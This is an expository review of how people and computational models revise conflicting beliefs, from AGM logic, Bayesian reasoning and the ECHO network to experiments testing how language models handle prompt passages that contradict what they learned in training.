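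Other evidence makes it more likely that the old theory survives. Shtulman and Legare cite studies in which patients with Alzheimer's disease defined life by motion, seldom named plants as living things, and judged the wind and the sun to be alive. These answers look more like an old theory of life than slowness with odd examples. Professional scientists also show the delay, as do people just trained to prefer science to intuition. Some hesitation may still come from ambiguous words. A person who is asked whether air has weight may first have to decide whether "weight" means heaviness in the hand or the pull of gravity.

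Brain imaging seems to show the conflict more directly. Masson and colleagues (2014) scanned physics experts and novices while they judged electric circuits, some of which looked plausible but could not work. Shtulman and Legare report that the experts showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, areas that researchers associate with noticing errors and inhibiting responses. The usual interpretation is that the experts still had the novice's idea of a circuit and had to suppress it.

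But those areas are active in many kinds of demanding task, so activity there is weak evidence of inhibition. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an area is active in 80% of tasks that require inhibition and 40% of tasks that don't. If the probability of inhibition was 50% before the scan, seeing activity raises it only to 67%, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The experts may also have shown more activity simply because they noticed that a circuit was wrong, which a novice with the misconception would not. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could show experts two equally difficult sets of faulty circuits, only one of which looks right to people with the misconception.

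## Formal and computer models of human revision

When two pieces of information conflict, a person has to choose which of several beliefs to treat as wrong, often without noticing. Logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to describe that choice in rules exact enough to calculate with or run as a program.

### Which belief has to go

Suppose Ana believes that it rained last night (p) and that if it rained, the lawn is wet (if p then q). So she also believes that the lawn is wet (q). Then she goes outside and finds it dry. She must give up q, and because her other two beliefs imply q, she must also give up either p or "if p then q". She can't tell which from the dry lawn alone.

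In the 1980s Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational way of changing beliefs should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls their AGM theory the dominant one in the field. It represents what a person believes as a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its own sentences. The theory distinguishes three operations on this set:

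- Expansion adds a sentence and whatever follows from it, without checking for contradictions.
- Contraction removes a sentence, together with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent.

To revise her beliefs, Ana first contracts her belief set by q and then adds "not q". The new set should resemble the old one as closely as possible, a principle called minimal change. She can keep p and conclude that rain doesn't always wet the lawn, or keep the rule and conclude that it didn't rain. Both options satisfy minimal change, so to choose between them she needs a ranking of how firmly she holds each belief, which logicians call epistemic entrenchment. If she heard the rain, for example, she will keep p and perhaps wonder whether someone covered the lawn.

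The theory takes this ranking as given, whereas psychologists such as Chinn and Brewer wanted to know what makes a belief entrenched. Without a sensible ranking, the AGM conditions are so weak that Ana could respond to the dry lawn by dropping all her earlier beliefs and accepting only "the lawn is dry" and its consequences.

They are too strict to describe people in one respect. Revision always accepts the new sentence, so Ana can't decide that she misjudged the lawn in poor light. The theory therefore leaves out ignoring and rejecting data, two of the most common ways people avoid changing their beliefs when they meet an anomaly.

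Logicians disagree about how to model belief revision, especially about the recovery postulate, which requires that someone who removes a belief and then puts it back regain all her original beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks that a colleague has a poodle, and therefore that he has a dog. Something makes her doubt that he has a dog, so she drops both beliefs. Later she sees him buying dog food and decides that he does have a dog. Recovery would also restore her belief in the poodle, although dog food is no evidence of breed.

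*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92% of revisions were non-minimal when people had an explanation for the contradiction, and that they changed 1.88 beliefs on average. These counts are evidence against minimal change as most people would understand it, but only indirect evidence about AGM. The researchers counted the statements on their own list, whereas an AGM belief set contains infinitely many sentences and stays the same whether someone writes two claims as two sentences or joins them with "and".

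The theory has a more basic limitation as an account of conceptual change, which is that its operations add sentences to a set or remove them without changing what their words mean. It can represent a student who stops believing that a thrown ball contains a force, but not how she comes to mean something different by "force". Thagard made much the same complaint about the logicians.

### Blaming something other than the theory

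In AGM, a person either holds a belief or does not. Probability theory lets a person become slightly less sure of several beliefs at once, which is useful when it is unclear which of them is wrong. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses this to explain how someone can reasonably keep a theory after it makes a false prediction.

Uranus is a real example of Lakatos's planet that strays from its predicted path. Astronomers had calculated its orbit from Newton's theory and the auxiliary hypothesis that no unknown planet was pulling on it. The failed prediction showed that at least one of the two was wrong, but not which one.

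Let H be Newton's theory and A the assumption that there is no unknown planet. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an astronomer gives H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and that the two are independent. If both are true, the strange orbit has a probability of only 0.01. In every other case its probability is 0.5. Bayes' rule says to multiply each combination's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence, and then divide by the total:

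| Combination | Prior | Probability of evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.0054 | 0.023 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.1800 | 0.765 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.0300 | 0.127 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.085 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2354 | 1.000 |

The posterior probability of H is the sum of the two rows in which H is true, 0.023 + 0.765, or about 0.79. The posterior probability of A is 0.023 + 0.127, or about 0.15. The astronomer remains fairly confident in Newton's theory and now thinks there is probably another planet. Observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846.

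The astronomer followed the rules of probability, even if he seemed to be making excuses. So keeping a theory after a failed prediction does not show that a person is irrational. Gershman claims only this, and he calls it an open question whether people really reason this way. The calculation also starts from the 0.9 without justifying it. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, used the same method to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. He proposed a planet called Vulcan and died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet, and the error was in Newton's theory.

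Resistance stops being reasonable when the excuse is too unlikely or accounts too poorly for the evidence. If the astronomer had been 99% sure that there was no other planet, the probability of H would have fallen to 0.21. If an unknown planet would have made this particular orbit only 10% likely instead of 50%, the probability of H would have fallen to about 0.45.

The effect of later anomalies also depends on whether they involve the same auxiliary. Suppose the astronomer finds two more anomalies just as damaging as the first, and each depends on a new assumption that he is 60% sure of. His confidence in H falls from 0.79 to 0.60 and then to 0.39, so he ends up doubting Newton. But if every anomaly depends on A, which he already doubts, his confidence in H never falls below 0.78. Similarly, if someone has decided that a newspaper is unreliable, further reports from it hardly affect her,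 however many there are, while a few from independent sources might. Gershman thinks this is why campaigns against climate science attack the scientists' honesty instead of disputing one finding at a time.

People protect their theories in this way only if they expect just a few auxiliary hypotheses to be likely, and expect those few to predict the evidence strongly. Gershman cites some evidence that people have these expectations. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it worked by chance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues have shown that adults also readily invent auxiliary hypotheses, but have not shown that adults weigh these hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires.

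A gambling experiment came closer to a direct test. Players chose between two mines that might contain gold or rocks. Some players knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly put gold in the mines, so finding gold was weak evidence that a mine was good. Others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced gold with rocks. Players facing the bandit learned more from gold, and those with the tycoon learned more from rocks, as the theory predicts. But players also generally learned more from good outcomes, which the theory alone doesn't explain. In other experiments, people used both their prior beliefs and the evidence but didn't combine them exactly according to Bayes' rule. Gershman acknowledged that nobody had yet tested his account systematically by measuring people's hypotheses and probabilities beforehand.

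In this example, the evidence always lowers the probability of H, at least a little. But in the capital punishment experiment, both sides became more convinced of their original views after reading the same two studies. Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues (2020), in *“Anti-Bayesian” updating in cognition and perception*, count this as updating in the wrong direction. On Gershman's account, however, the readers may differ in their auxiliary hypotheses. Readers who suspect researchers of bias can take a study that contradicts their view as further evidence of that bias. That would make the pattern rational, but there would need to be evidence that readers held this suspicion before they read the studies.

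### A network that settles on the best explanation

Few people could say how probable an observation would be if one of their theories were false. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, describes a program called ECHO that works without these probabilities. A researcher enters which claims explain others and which claims contradict each other.

ECHO represents each claim as a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it explains, so the two raise each other's activation. If an explanation needs several hypotheses, positive links also join them to each other, but every link in that explanation is weaker, which favours explanations with fewer hypotheses. Negative links join claims that contradict each other or compete to explain the same thing. Observations also get some activation from a special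 unit whose activation is always 1.

Suppose the kitchen light is out, which either a burnt-out bulb or a power cut would explain. In Thagard's ECHO model, with his usual settings (0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and a decay of 0.05 per cycle), both hypotheses settle at an activation of about 0.17. Now suppose the fridge has stopped too, which only the power cut explains. The power cut rises to about 0.51 and the bulb falls to about −0.17. ECHO has gone from weakly accepting the burnt-out bulb to rejecting it, although nobody has checked the bulb. Someone who reasons like this gives up a belief because a rival explains more, even if no observation contradicts it.

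Ranney and Thagard (1988), in *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision In Naive Physics*, used ECHO to simulate people learning physics. One of them, Pat, thought a heavy object dropped by a walking man would fall straight down. Later she correctly predicted that an object thrown at an angle would follow a curve. She then noticed that the thrown object is moving horizontally at the top of its path, just like the dropped object when the man lets go. If the dropped object fell straight down, the thrown one should stop moving forward at the top and do the same, which didn't fit her experience. After ignoring the problem for a while, she decided the man's object must curve forward too.

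The researchers gave ECHO the beliefs and explanations that Pat had expressed about the dropped object, then added those about the thrown object after 15 cycles. The activation of "carried objects fall straight down" rose, then fell until ECHO rejected the claim, while the idea of a curved path became accepted. The program reproduced both the order and the outcome of Pat's changes.

They also simulated "Hal", a composite of several people who expected a pendulum bob to fly sideways if someone released it at the end of its swing. It actually drops straight down, because for an instant it isn't moving. Marking the straight drop as an observation changed several connected beliefs in the simulation. ECHO accepted the ​drop and also that the bob stops, which it had previously rejected.

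The researchers wrote the list of claims by hand, decided which claims explained which, and chose when to add new ones. They admitted that it was hard not to add an obvious link that Pat had never mentioned. The numerical settings seem to have mattered less, since one set worked for both Pat and Hal and the researchers could vary each setting within a range. But even a network with the right links can omit something the person knows. *Assessing Explanatory Coherence* describes Patricia Schank and Ranney's simulations of how people judged claims in short texts. The encodings written in advance did not fully capture how readers had understood the texts, probably because readers used other knowledge.

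ECHO also can't generate new ideas. The correct path was on its list of claims from the beginning, and Pat had considered it before she made her first prediction. Although she corrected the prediction, she still explained the curve by a "forward force". The simulation therefore models a choice between claims she already understood, which is easier than acquiring the physicist's concept of force.

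### A program that builds its own explanations

*Computational Conceptual Change* (Friedman, 2012) describes a program that assembles explanations from small pieces of knowledge, such as that fluid can flow from one container to another. If the program can explain something in more than one way, it compares the explanations and keeps the one it ranks highest. It then tries the new explanation on things it explained earlier. It can also store conflicting explanations in separate contexts.

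Someone who thinks summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun can explain why Chicago is hot in July, but not why Australia is cold then. In one of Friedman's four simulations, the program explains Chicago's seasons and then Australia's, and revises its account when it receives new information. In another, it reads sentences from a textbook and gradually repairs a faulty model of how blood circulates. In the other two, it learns about pushing, moving and blocking from examples, and develops and revises a concept similar to force. Friedman reports that in each case the program behaved much as students do.

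Friedman's program is more ambitious than ECHO because, in the force simulation, it changes what a quantity means and not only which claims it accepts. But Friedman still had to provide the knowledge, the rules for detecting contradictions, the preferences among explanations and the strategies for repairing an explanation that fails. The examples of motion came from sketches. For the force simulation, he had to approximate what students had observed in their lives, since nobody has a record of that. The seasons simulation treats the new information as credible from the start, which makes the program's task easier than that of pupils, who find it difficult to judge credibility.

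A simulation like this proves that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a certain pattern of change. It can also expose a step that a written theory leaves out unnoticed, because without that step the program stops or gives the wrong answer. It doesn't prove that people change their minds in the same way, since a program built on other assumptions might produce the same pattern. Thagard worked out how to turn ECHO's input into a network of probabilities. For his simulation of Copernicus's case against Ptolemy, the network would have needed 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could supply 469. He concluded that ECHO may be a practical approximation to reasoning with probabilities. If so, a match between ECHO and Pat can't show whether she was using ECHO's method or reasoning with probabilities.

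A prediction about something the programmer didn't already know is stronger evidence. When ECHO accepted that the bob drops straight down, it also lowered the acceptability of the claim that children can fly off the end of a playground swing. Hardly anyone in the original study had mentioned doubting that claim. Ranney and Thagard proposed asking new participants how sure they were about the swing after seeing the bob fall. If they stayed as sure as before, the network would have the wrong connections between their beliefs.

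### Do people revise towards what works?

AGM, Bayes' rule and ECHO all assume that people are trying to find out what is true. Ohlsson doubts this. He suggests that people keep a running estimate of how useful each belief has been for deciding what to do, which he calls the belief's cognitive utility. He borrows the idea from ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of the mind, which applies it to rules for action.

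After each use, the utility u of a belief moves part of the way towards the reward R that the action brought: new u = old u + α(R − old u). Suppose α is 0.2, every success brings a reward of 1, and a new belief starts at zero. Over its first five successful uses, its utility rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. If the old belief has a utility of 0.6, the new one overtakes it on the fifth use, even though the old belief's utility has not changed. In Ohlsson's view, change comes from the success of the new idea, and people need not be dissatisfied with the old one.

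This explains several things that are hard to explain with the classic theory. Learners can keep two contradictory ideas because both can be useful, even though they can't both be true. Treating the earth as flat is good enough for drawing a map, while treating it as round is better for sailing around the world. A false belief can also guide action well. The idea that a moving object needs a constant push is wrong, but it works reliably for moving furniture because of friction. A student who only listens to a lesson never uses the new idea, so it can't gain utility.

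Ohlsson points out that this account has trouble explaining how a new belief first comes to be used. In ACT-R, the chance of using a rule is its share of the total utility of all the rules that apply. A new belief with no utility would therefore never be used and could never gain any. He suggests giving new beliefs an average starting utility, or finding situations where only the new belief applies. A teacher could create such situations by setting problems that the old idea doesn't cover.

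Ohlsson's evidence is mostly what he calls informal observation, such as that many people have firm opinions on economic policy without having seen any data. That is a fair point about where opinions come from, but it doesn't show that usefulness changes them. I don't see how most people's views on austerity would ever be tested in action. Ohlsson also says that change has to be gradual, but virtually all of the people behind Hal revised some beliefs after one surprising observation, before the new idea had helped them do anything. And if the reward depends on a correct prediction, as it often does in a physics course, then truth matters in his theory after all.

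### The cost of rebuilding

A belief may also survive because replacing it would take too much work, since beliefs depend on one another and changing one means adjusting others. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025), in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, argue that resistance to changing beliefs is a rational compromise between coherence, accuracy and the amount of computation required. They compare a person to Otto Neurath's sailors, who must repair their ship at sea and can replace only a little of it at a time.

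The argument belongs to a wider approach that explains thought as the best use of limited computational resources (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020, *Resource-rational analysis*). Suppose that ten of a student's beliefs depend on her idea of force, and that rethinking each one takes one unit of effort. A correct idea of force would be worth 15 units of effort to her. If she thinks the teacher's idea has a 50% chance of being right, her expected gain is 7.5 units, which is less than the 10 units of effort required, so it makes sense to wait. At 80%, the expected gain is 12 units, so it makes sense to start rethinking her beliefs.

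In Gershman's account, resistance depends on how sure the student is of her theory and of the auxiliary hypotheses. Here it also depends on how much she would have to rebuild, so two equally sure students could reasonably respond differently. The preprint *Patterns of belief perseverance and polarization reflect a resource-rational balance* combines this kind of reasoning with reasoning closer to Ohlsson's. It proposes that people approximate Bayesian updating while balancing the value of accuracy against the practical value of holding a belief.

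Mandelbaum and his co-authors object that limited resources don't obviously explain why people sometimes update in the wrong direction, since saving effort should only make them update too little. Their other example is the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect the larger one to be heavier.

The argument that people keep beliefs that would take a lot of effort to replace is also too easy to apply afterwards, because one can always say that a surviving belief must have been hard to replace. An experimenter could avoid this by varying that effort. Two groups could learn the same invented theory from the same evidence, and one group could then use it to work out many further conclusions. If both groups were equally sure of the theory but the group with more conclusions resisted a correction more, that would support Papakonstantinou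 and Lagnado. Helping that group rework its conclusions should then reduce the resistance, even without new evidence against the theory.

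## Experiments that put contradicting text in a model's prompt

To create a context-memory conflict, researchers ask a language model a question without giving it any supporting text, then give it a text that contradicts its answer. Because the text doesn't change the model's weights, they can repeat the question in a new conversation with a different text. Most of these studies have a practical purpose, because many chatbots search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The text they find may be more recent than the model's training data, or it may be wrong.

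### From swapped words to convincing documents

The influential early study *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) suggested that models tend to keep answers learned in training even when a passage in the prompt contradicts them. The researchers took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. When asked whom the US had fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

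The experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. The memorization ratio is p_o/(p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original answer and p_s is the share that match the altered passage. If a model gives the original answer, "Germany", in 30% of cases, the altered passage's answer, "Taiwan", in 50%, and something else in the rest, the ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

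One of their tests already examined plausibility by putting an answer of the wrong kind into the passage, so that the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. When a name replaced a date or number, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It adopted nonsensical answers much more often when they replaced a name. Further training on altered passages removed most of the tendency to keep original answers, lowering the memorization ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. How much a model relies on a passage therefore depends partly on its training.

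Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected the word swaps were to blame. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA but still places the Washington Monument there is incoherent, and a good reader might well distrust it. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. One passage presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions its royal palace, museums and galleries.

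They also checked more carefully what each model knew. The model had to answer a question, write down the background to its answer, and give the same answer again when it received that background as evidence. On questions about named people and things, GPT-4 kept its own answer in 8.9% of cases when it received only two false passages, and ChatGPT did so in 3.7%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference between the two studies to the quality of the evidence.

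When the prompt contained one passage supporting the model's original answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept its answer in 65.4% of cases and ChatGPT in 43.0%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the label is doubtful because two equally credible passages that point in opposite directions should cancel out under Bayes' rule, leaving the original answer in place. By that standard, ChatGPT gave up its answers too often.

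The effect of order is harder to defend. Llama2-7B, a small model, kept its answer in 33% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 83% when it came last. GPT-4's answers hardly changed with the order. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models consistently favoured the earlier evidence. Any experiment with paired passages therefore has to vary which one comes first.

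*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong the document was, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records. It multiplied numbers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly different or ridiculous ones ("Bob Green" became "Blob Lawnface"). One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

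In general, the models followed the document less often the further it departed from the truth and the higher the probability they had given their own answer. Each extra ten percentage points lowered the chance of following the document by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Similarly, theories of how people revise concepts consider how well new information fits background knowledge, and people with better support for their view are more resistant to changing it.

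However, multiplying a number doesn't always make it less plausible. For the Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating, the data set gives 49.45 seconds as the correct answer, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. The answer that is supposed to be wildly wrong, 8 minutes and 10 seconds, is more believable, and GPT-4o accepted it.

When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, all six models followed the document in 79% to 90% of cases. A model that tends to follow documents will therefore make mistakes in an experiment full of false ones, but the same tendency may help it answer correctly in ordinary use.

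### Plausibility borrowed from research on people

These experiments varied plausibility without a theory of it, but Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) borrowed one for *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*. They cite the 1982 article by Posner and his co-authors, and Vosniadou and Brewer's study of children's ideas of the earth, for the view that people deal with a conflict by judging whether the new idea is reasonable. They then quote a definition of plausibility, which they credit to the 1992 revision of the classic theory, and reduce it to two criteria: a plausible claim agrees with real-world or common-sense knowledge, and it does not violate basic principles of logic. A 2026 revision of their study extended it from three models to six and changed some of the conclusions.

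Their main example concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Suppose a model attributes the grooves to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. A passage contradicts this plausibly if it attributes them to the gravitational pull of Mars, and implausibly if it attributes them to a dance party. In another example, a moose becomes prime minister of Canada. Sun and colleagues count this as a violation of logic because a prime minister must be human. But that requirement is a fact about politics, so the first criterion would already exclude this example.

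The researchers took their questions from two existing collections in which each question has at least two acceptable answers. To find out what a model believed, they asked it in several differently worded prompts whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the others. That left 177 of roughly 13,700 questions for OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2. They then paired each remaining question with three kinds of context: a passage that supported the model's answer, a plausible contradiction and an implausible one.

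The models had to do five different tasks with these passages:

- Copy the sentence that answers the question.
- Answer from the passage alone.
- Ignore the passage and answer from memory.
- Combine the passage with memory and report both answers.
- Read two passages, one on each side, and report both answers.

All tasks except copying were multiple choice, and a model could select more than one option. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of modest size, as percentages that include partial credit. The last column covers plausible contradictions with an added explanation.

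| Task | Agrees | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| Passage alone | 82.1 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| Memory alone | 84.4 | 50.3 | 65.8 | 31.2 |
| Passage and memory | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 60.5 |
| Two passages | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 59.8 |

Contradictions barely affected copying but interfered with every other task. Plausibility had the clearest effect when the models had to answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. All six models did worse with the plausible contradiction than with the implausible one, even though the prompt told them to ignore the passage.

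This would be expected if plausible claims attract models more strongly, as they are thought to attract people. But the plausible answers also came from the original collections and were acceptable answers themselves. For example, one question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. A model that answers "fishing" is then given a passage saying that many residents work in IT, medicine and other fields. Many other residents could still fish, so the passage doesn't strictly contradict that answer, and a careful person might hesitate too. Some of GPT-5.2's 55-point fall may therefore come from questions whose second answer is about as good as the first.

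The models showed no such pattern when answering from the passage alone. Qwen2.5-14B scored 73% with plausible contradictions and 44% with implausible ones, whereas Mistral-7B scored 29% and 39%. If plausibility generally made models more receptive to a passage, every model should have scored higher with the plausible contradictions.

### Pairs, explanations and repetition

With two passages, all six models scored higher when the contradiction was implausible than when it was plausible (66.6% versus 59.7% for GPT-5.2). Sun and colleagues conclude that models do not necessarily rely more on a more plausible passage, which they call counterintuitive.

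This result is less surprising given how the task was scored. A model earned full marks by reporting both answers, and under the usual formula for partial credit, reporting only one of two correct answers scores 67%. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right pair in 1.3% of cases with a plausible contradiction and 14.3% with an implausible one. That difference alone would account for about 4 points of the 7-point gap in the table. So the score mainly measures how often the model mentions both answers, and is weak evidence of which passage it relies on. Models may simply be more likely to report a disagreement when one side is implausible.

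The first version of the study reported the opposite, with accuracy at least 10% higher for plausible pairs in all three models. The revision includes a check limited to questions that a model always got right when the passage agreed with it, and the researchers write that the trends persist. But the figures printed for that check still follow the first version's pattern. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scores 75.6% when answering from memory with plausible contradictions and 59.2% with implausible ones. Until someone repeats the experiment, the effect of plausibility in pairs is uncertain.

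Models relied more on a plausible passage when it included an explanation. In the Kodimunai case, the added text describes how rising education and nearby cities drew residents into the professions. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding explanations raised the score by 14 points when the model was supposed to use the passage and lowered it by 19 when it wasn't. These explanations resemble ordinary expository text more than refutation text, because GPT-4o wrote them under instructions not to force a contrast between the two answers.

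The explained passages were also longer, so Sun and colleagues repeated the plain passage until it was about as long. Repetition helped the models answer from the passage at least as much as a carefully written explanation did, and distracted them less when they had to answer from memory. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly reports that repeated information can reverse a model's preference between sources, and that instructions in the prompt don't sufficiently prevent this. In Rescher's account of plausibility, repeating a claim from the same source shouldn't make it more plausible. Repetition also gives a reader no new reasons to believe the claim, so its effect on the models fits none of the rational accounts of human revision.

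A conflict can also mislead a model that grades other models. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers with a reference and told it not to check facts. One passage said people can treat a toothache at home, and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The reference answer was "yes", and the graded model had repeated the passage, but GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

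In a sample of 50 responses, agreement between GPT-4o and the human graders had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on a third of the responses, the humans agreed with each other on about four more responses than they did with GPT-4o. The toothache case shows that the problem exists, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

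### Whose judgment of plausibility?

In the human theories, the learner judges plausibility, but in this experiment GPT-4o did. It had to rewrite the original passages to be "as implausible as possible" while still being able to trick an average person. Its instructions included a sample passage in which the US Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752. A model then rated each rewritten passage from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to be true, with the original passages as examples of a 5.

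The experiment did not have the tested models rate how plausible the passages were. A small model that has not learned when torpedoes appeared might not treat 1752 as implausible. Also, only the implausible passages were edited by a model, GPT-4o, which was instructed to remove any explanation from them. The two kinds of contradiction therefore differ in explanation and style as well as in plausibility.

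Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, come closer to the human definition. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a model wrote a document supporting a wrong answer. In one case, a man with a stab wound needs blood drained from around his heart, but the document supports draining the space around his lungs. A user then asks for help with a task based on the document, such as updating an emergency department's protocol.

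As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that pointed out the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. All five models showed this pattern to some degree. It also held when each model rated the plausibility of its own evidence, so it does not depend on an outside judge. The models pointed out crude errors more often than subtle ones, which are also the ones a user is least likely to catch.

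This resembles the finding that people accept what seems plausible, but the process may be different. Dissatisfaction and reappraisal both require the learner to notice that two ideas conflict, and the models that did not mention a conflict may not have detected one. In an accompanying multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and most of the responses that adopted the false answer did not. Plausibility may have helped the false claims by making the conflict harder to detect, rather than by making the new idea a serious rival to the old one.

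The ratings can't show whether judging a document implausible leads a model to detect a conflict, because a model that has already detected an error will probably rate the document as less plausible. Luo and colleagues also found cases in which a model rated a document as fully plausible but objected to it when a user asked for help with it. Asking a language model how plausible a claim is may therefore not reveal how the model will treat that claim. The 2016 model of human plausibility allows for a similar mismatch in people, since it distinguishes quick, implicit judgments from deliberate ones.

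*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) also took its measure of belief from the tested models. It asked them to classify facts about Czech and Slovak subjects as true, false or fictional, and to turn the same facts into text. False facts lowered the quality of the text by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, which agrees with the small effect of conflict on copying. But the effect was three to four times as large when a different model graded the text.

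Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to words instead of asking it questions. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) confirmed that models find it more probable that Mary digs a hole with a shovel than with a fork. If the text has introduced Mary as a surprising person, human readers process "fork" more easily than "shovel", but the models tested still gave "shovel" the higher probability. Word probabilities may therefore reflect what usually happens better than what a reader would find fitting.

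### The source of a claim

Sun and colleagues used two criteria, logical consistency and fit with background knowledge. Only the second is among the five screening principles in the 2016 model. The criteria leave out the other four, which are complexity, conjecture, the credibility of the source, and mental shortcuts. The experiments with explanations and repetition involve some of these four but don't measure them. Source credibility is the most serious omission, because Rescher based plausibility on it.

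Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested the effect of a source by changing only its label. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. They ended each prompt by saying that a group of friends, domain experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. The group had one, three, five or nine members. The stated answer was randomly set to be right half the time, so it carried no information about the truth.

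With a group of nine that was wrong, the models gave the group's answer this often:

| Questions | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. On the reading questions, the models got 10% to 12% wrong without a group. A wrong answer from nine language models changed that rate little, while a wrong answer from nine experts changed it a lot.

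In Bajaj and Tiganj's second experiment, one human and one language model gave a model conflicting advice. When the model changed the answer it had given without advice, its new answer matched an expert human's in 91% of cases for reading, 95% for reasoning and 81% for moral judgment. If the human was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%.

The direction is striking, but the models seldom changed their answers. On the reading questions, they did so in 7.1% of cases with an expert. An expert could only change an answer by disagreeing with it, which happened in half the cases, so a disagreeing expert changed about 13% of answers. A disagreeing language model opposed by an expert changed about 1%.

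Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller effects. For Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions, the researchers measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When the prompt included a wrong answer from nine experts, the odds of that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900 on average, compared with about 40 for nine language models and about 10 for nine friends. A model that was sure enough at the start could still give its original answer after such a shift, much as a person may become less certain without changing their mind.

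These results support including source credibility in any account of what models accept. Deferring to experts is sensible when one knows nothing else about them, and the models had no evidence that the experts' answers were random. Larger groups also had more influence, which fits probability better than it fits Rescher's rule that only the best source counts.

Still, calling this "revision" overstates the result. The answer without advice came from a separate prompt, so the model never held one view and then abandoned it after seeing new evidence.

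How credible a document looks has had less effect. Luo and colleagues presented each false claim as a casual social-media post, an encyclopedia-style article or a formal paper. Most models cooperated about equally with all three. Claude Sonnet 5 cooperated less as the documents became more formal, possibly because the longer ones contained more false detail for it to detect. *Whose Facts Win?* found that models' stated preferences among sources differed significantly from their behaviour.

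### Following a passage without believing it

If a prompt tells a model to use only the passage, and the model then attributes the grooves on Phobos to gravity, it has followed the instruction. It may have done so without believing the passage, as a historian can report Ptolemy's view of the planets without believing it. A high score on this task therefore doesn't show that the model accepted the passage. A model may also score low only because it followed the instruction badly.

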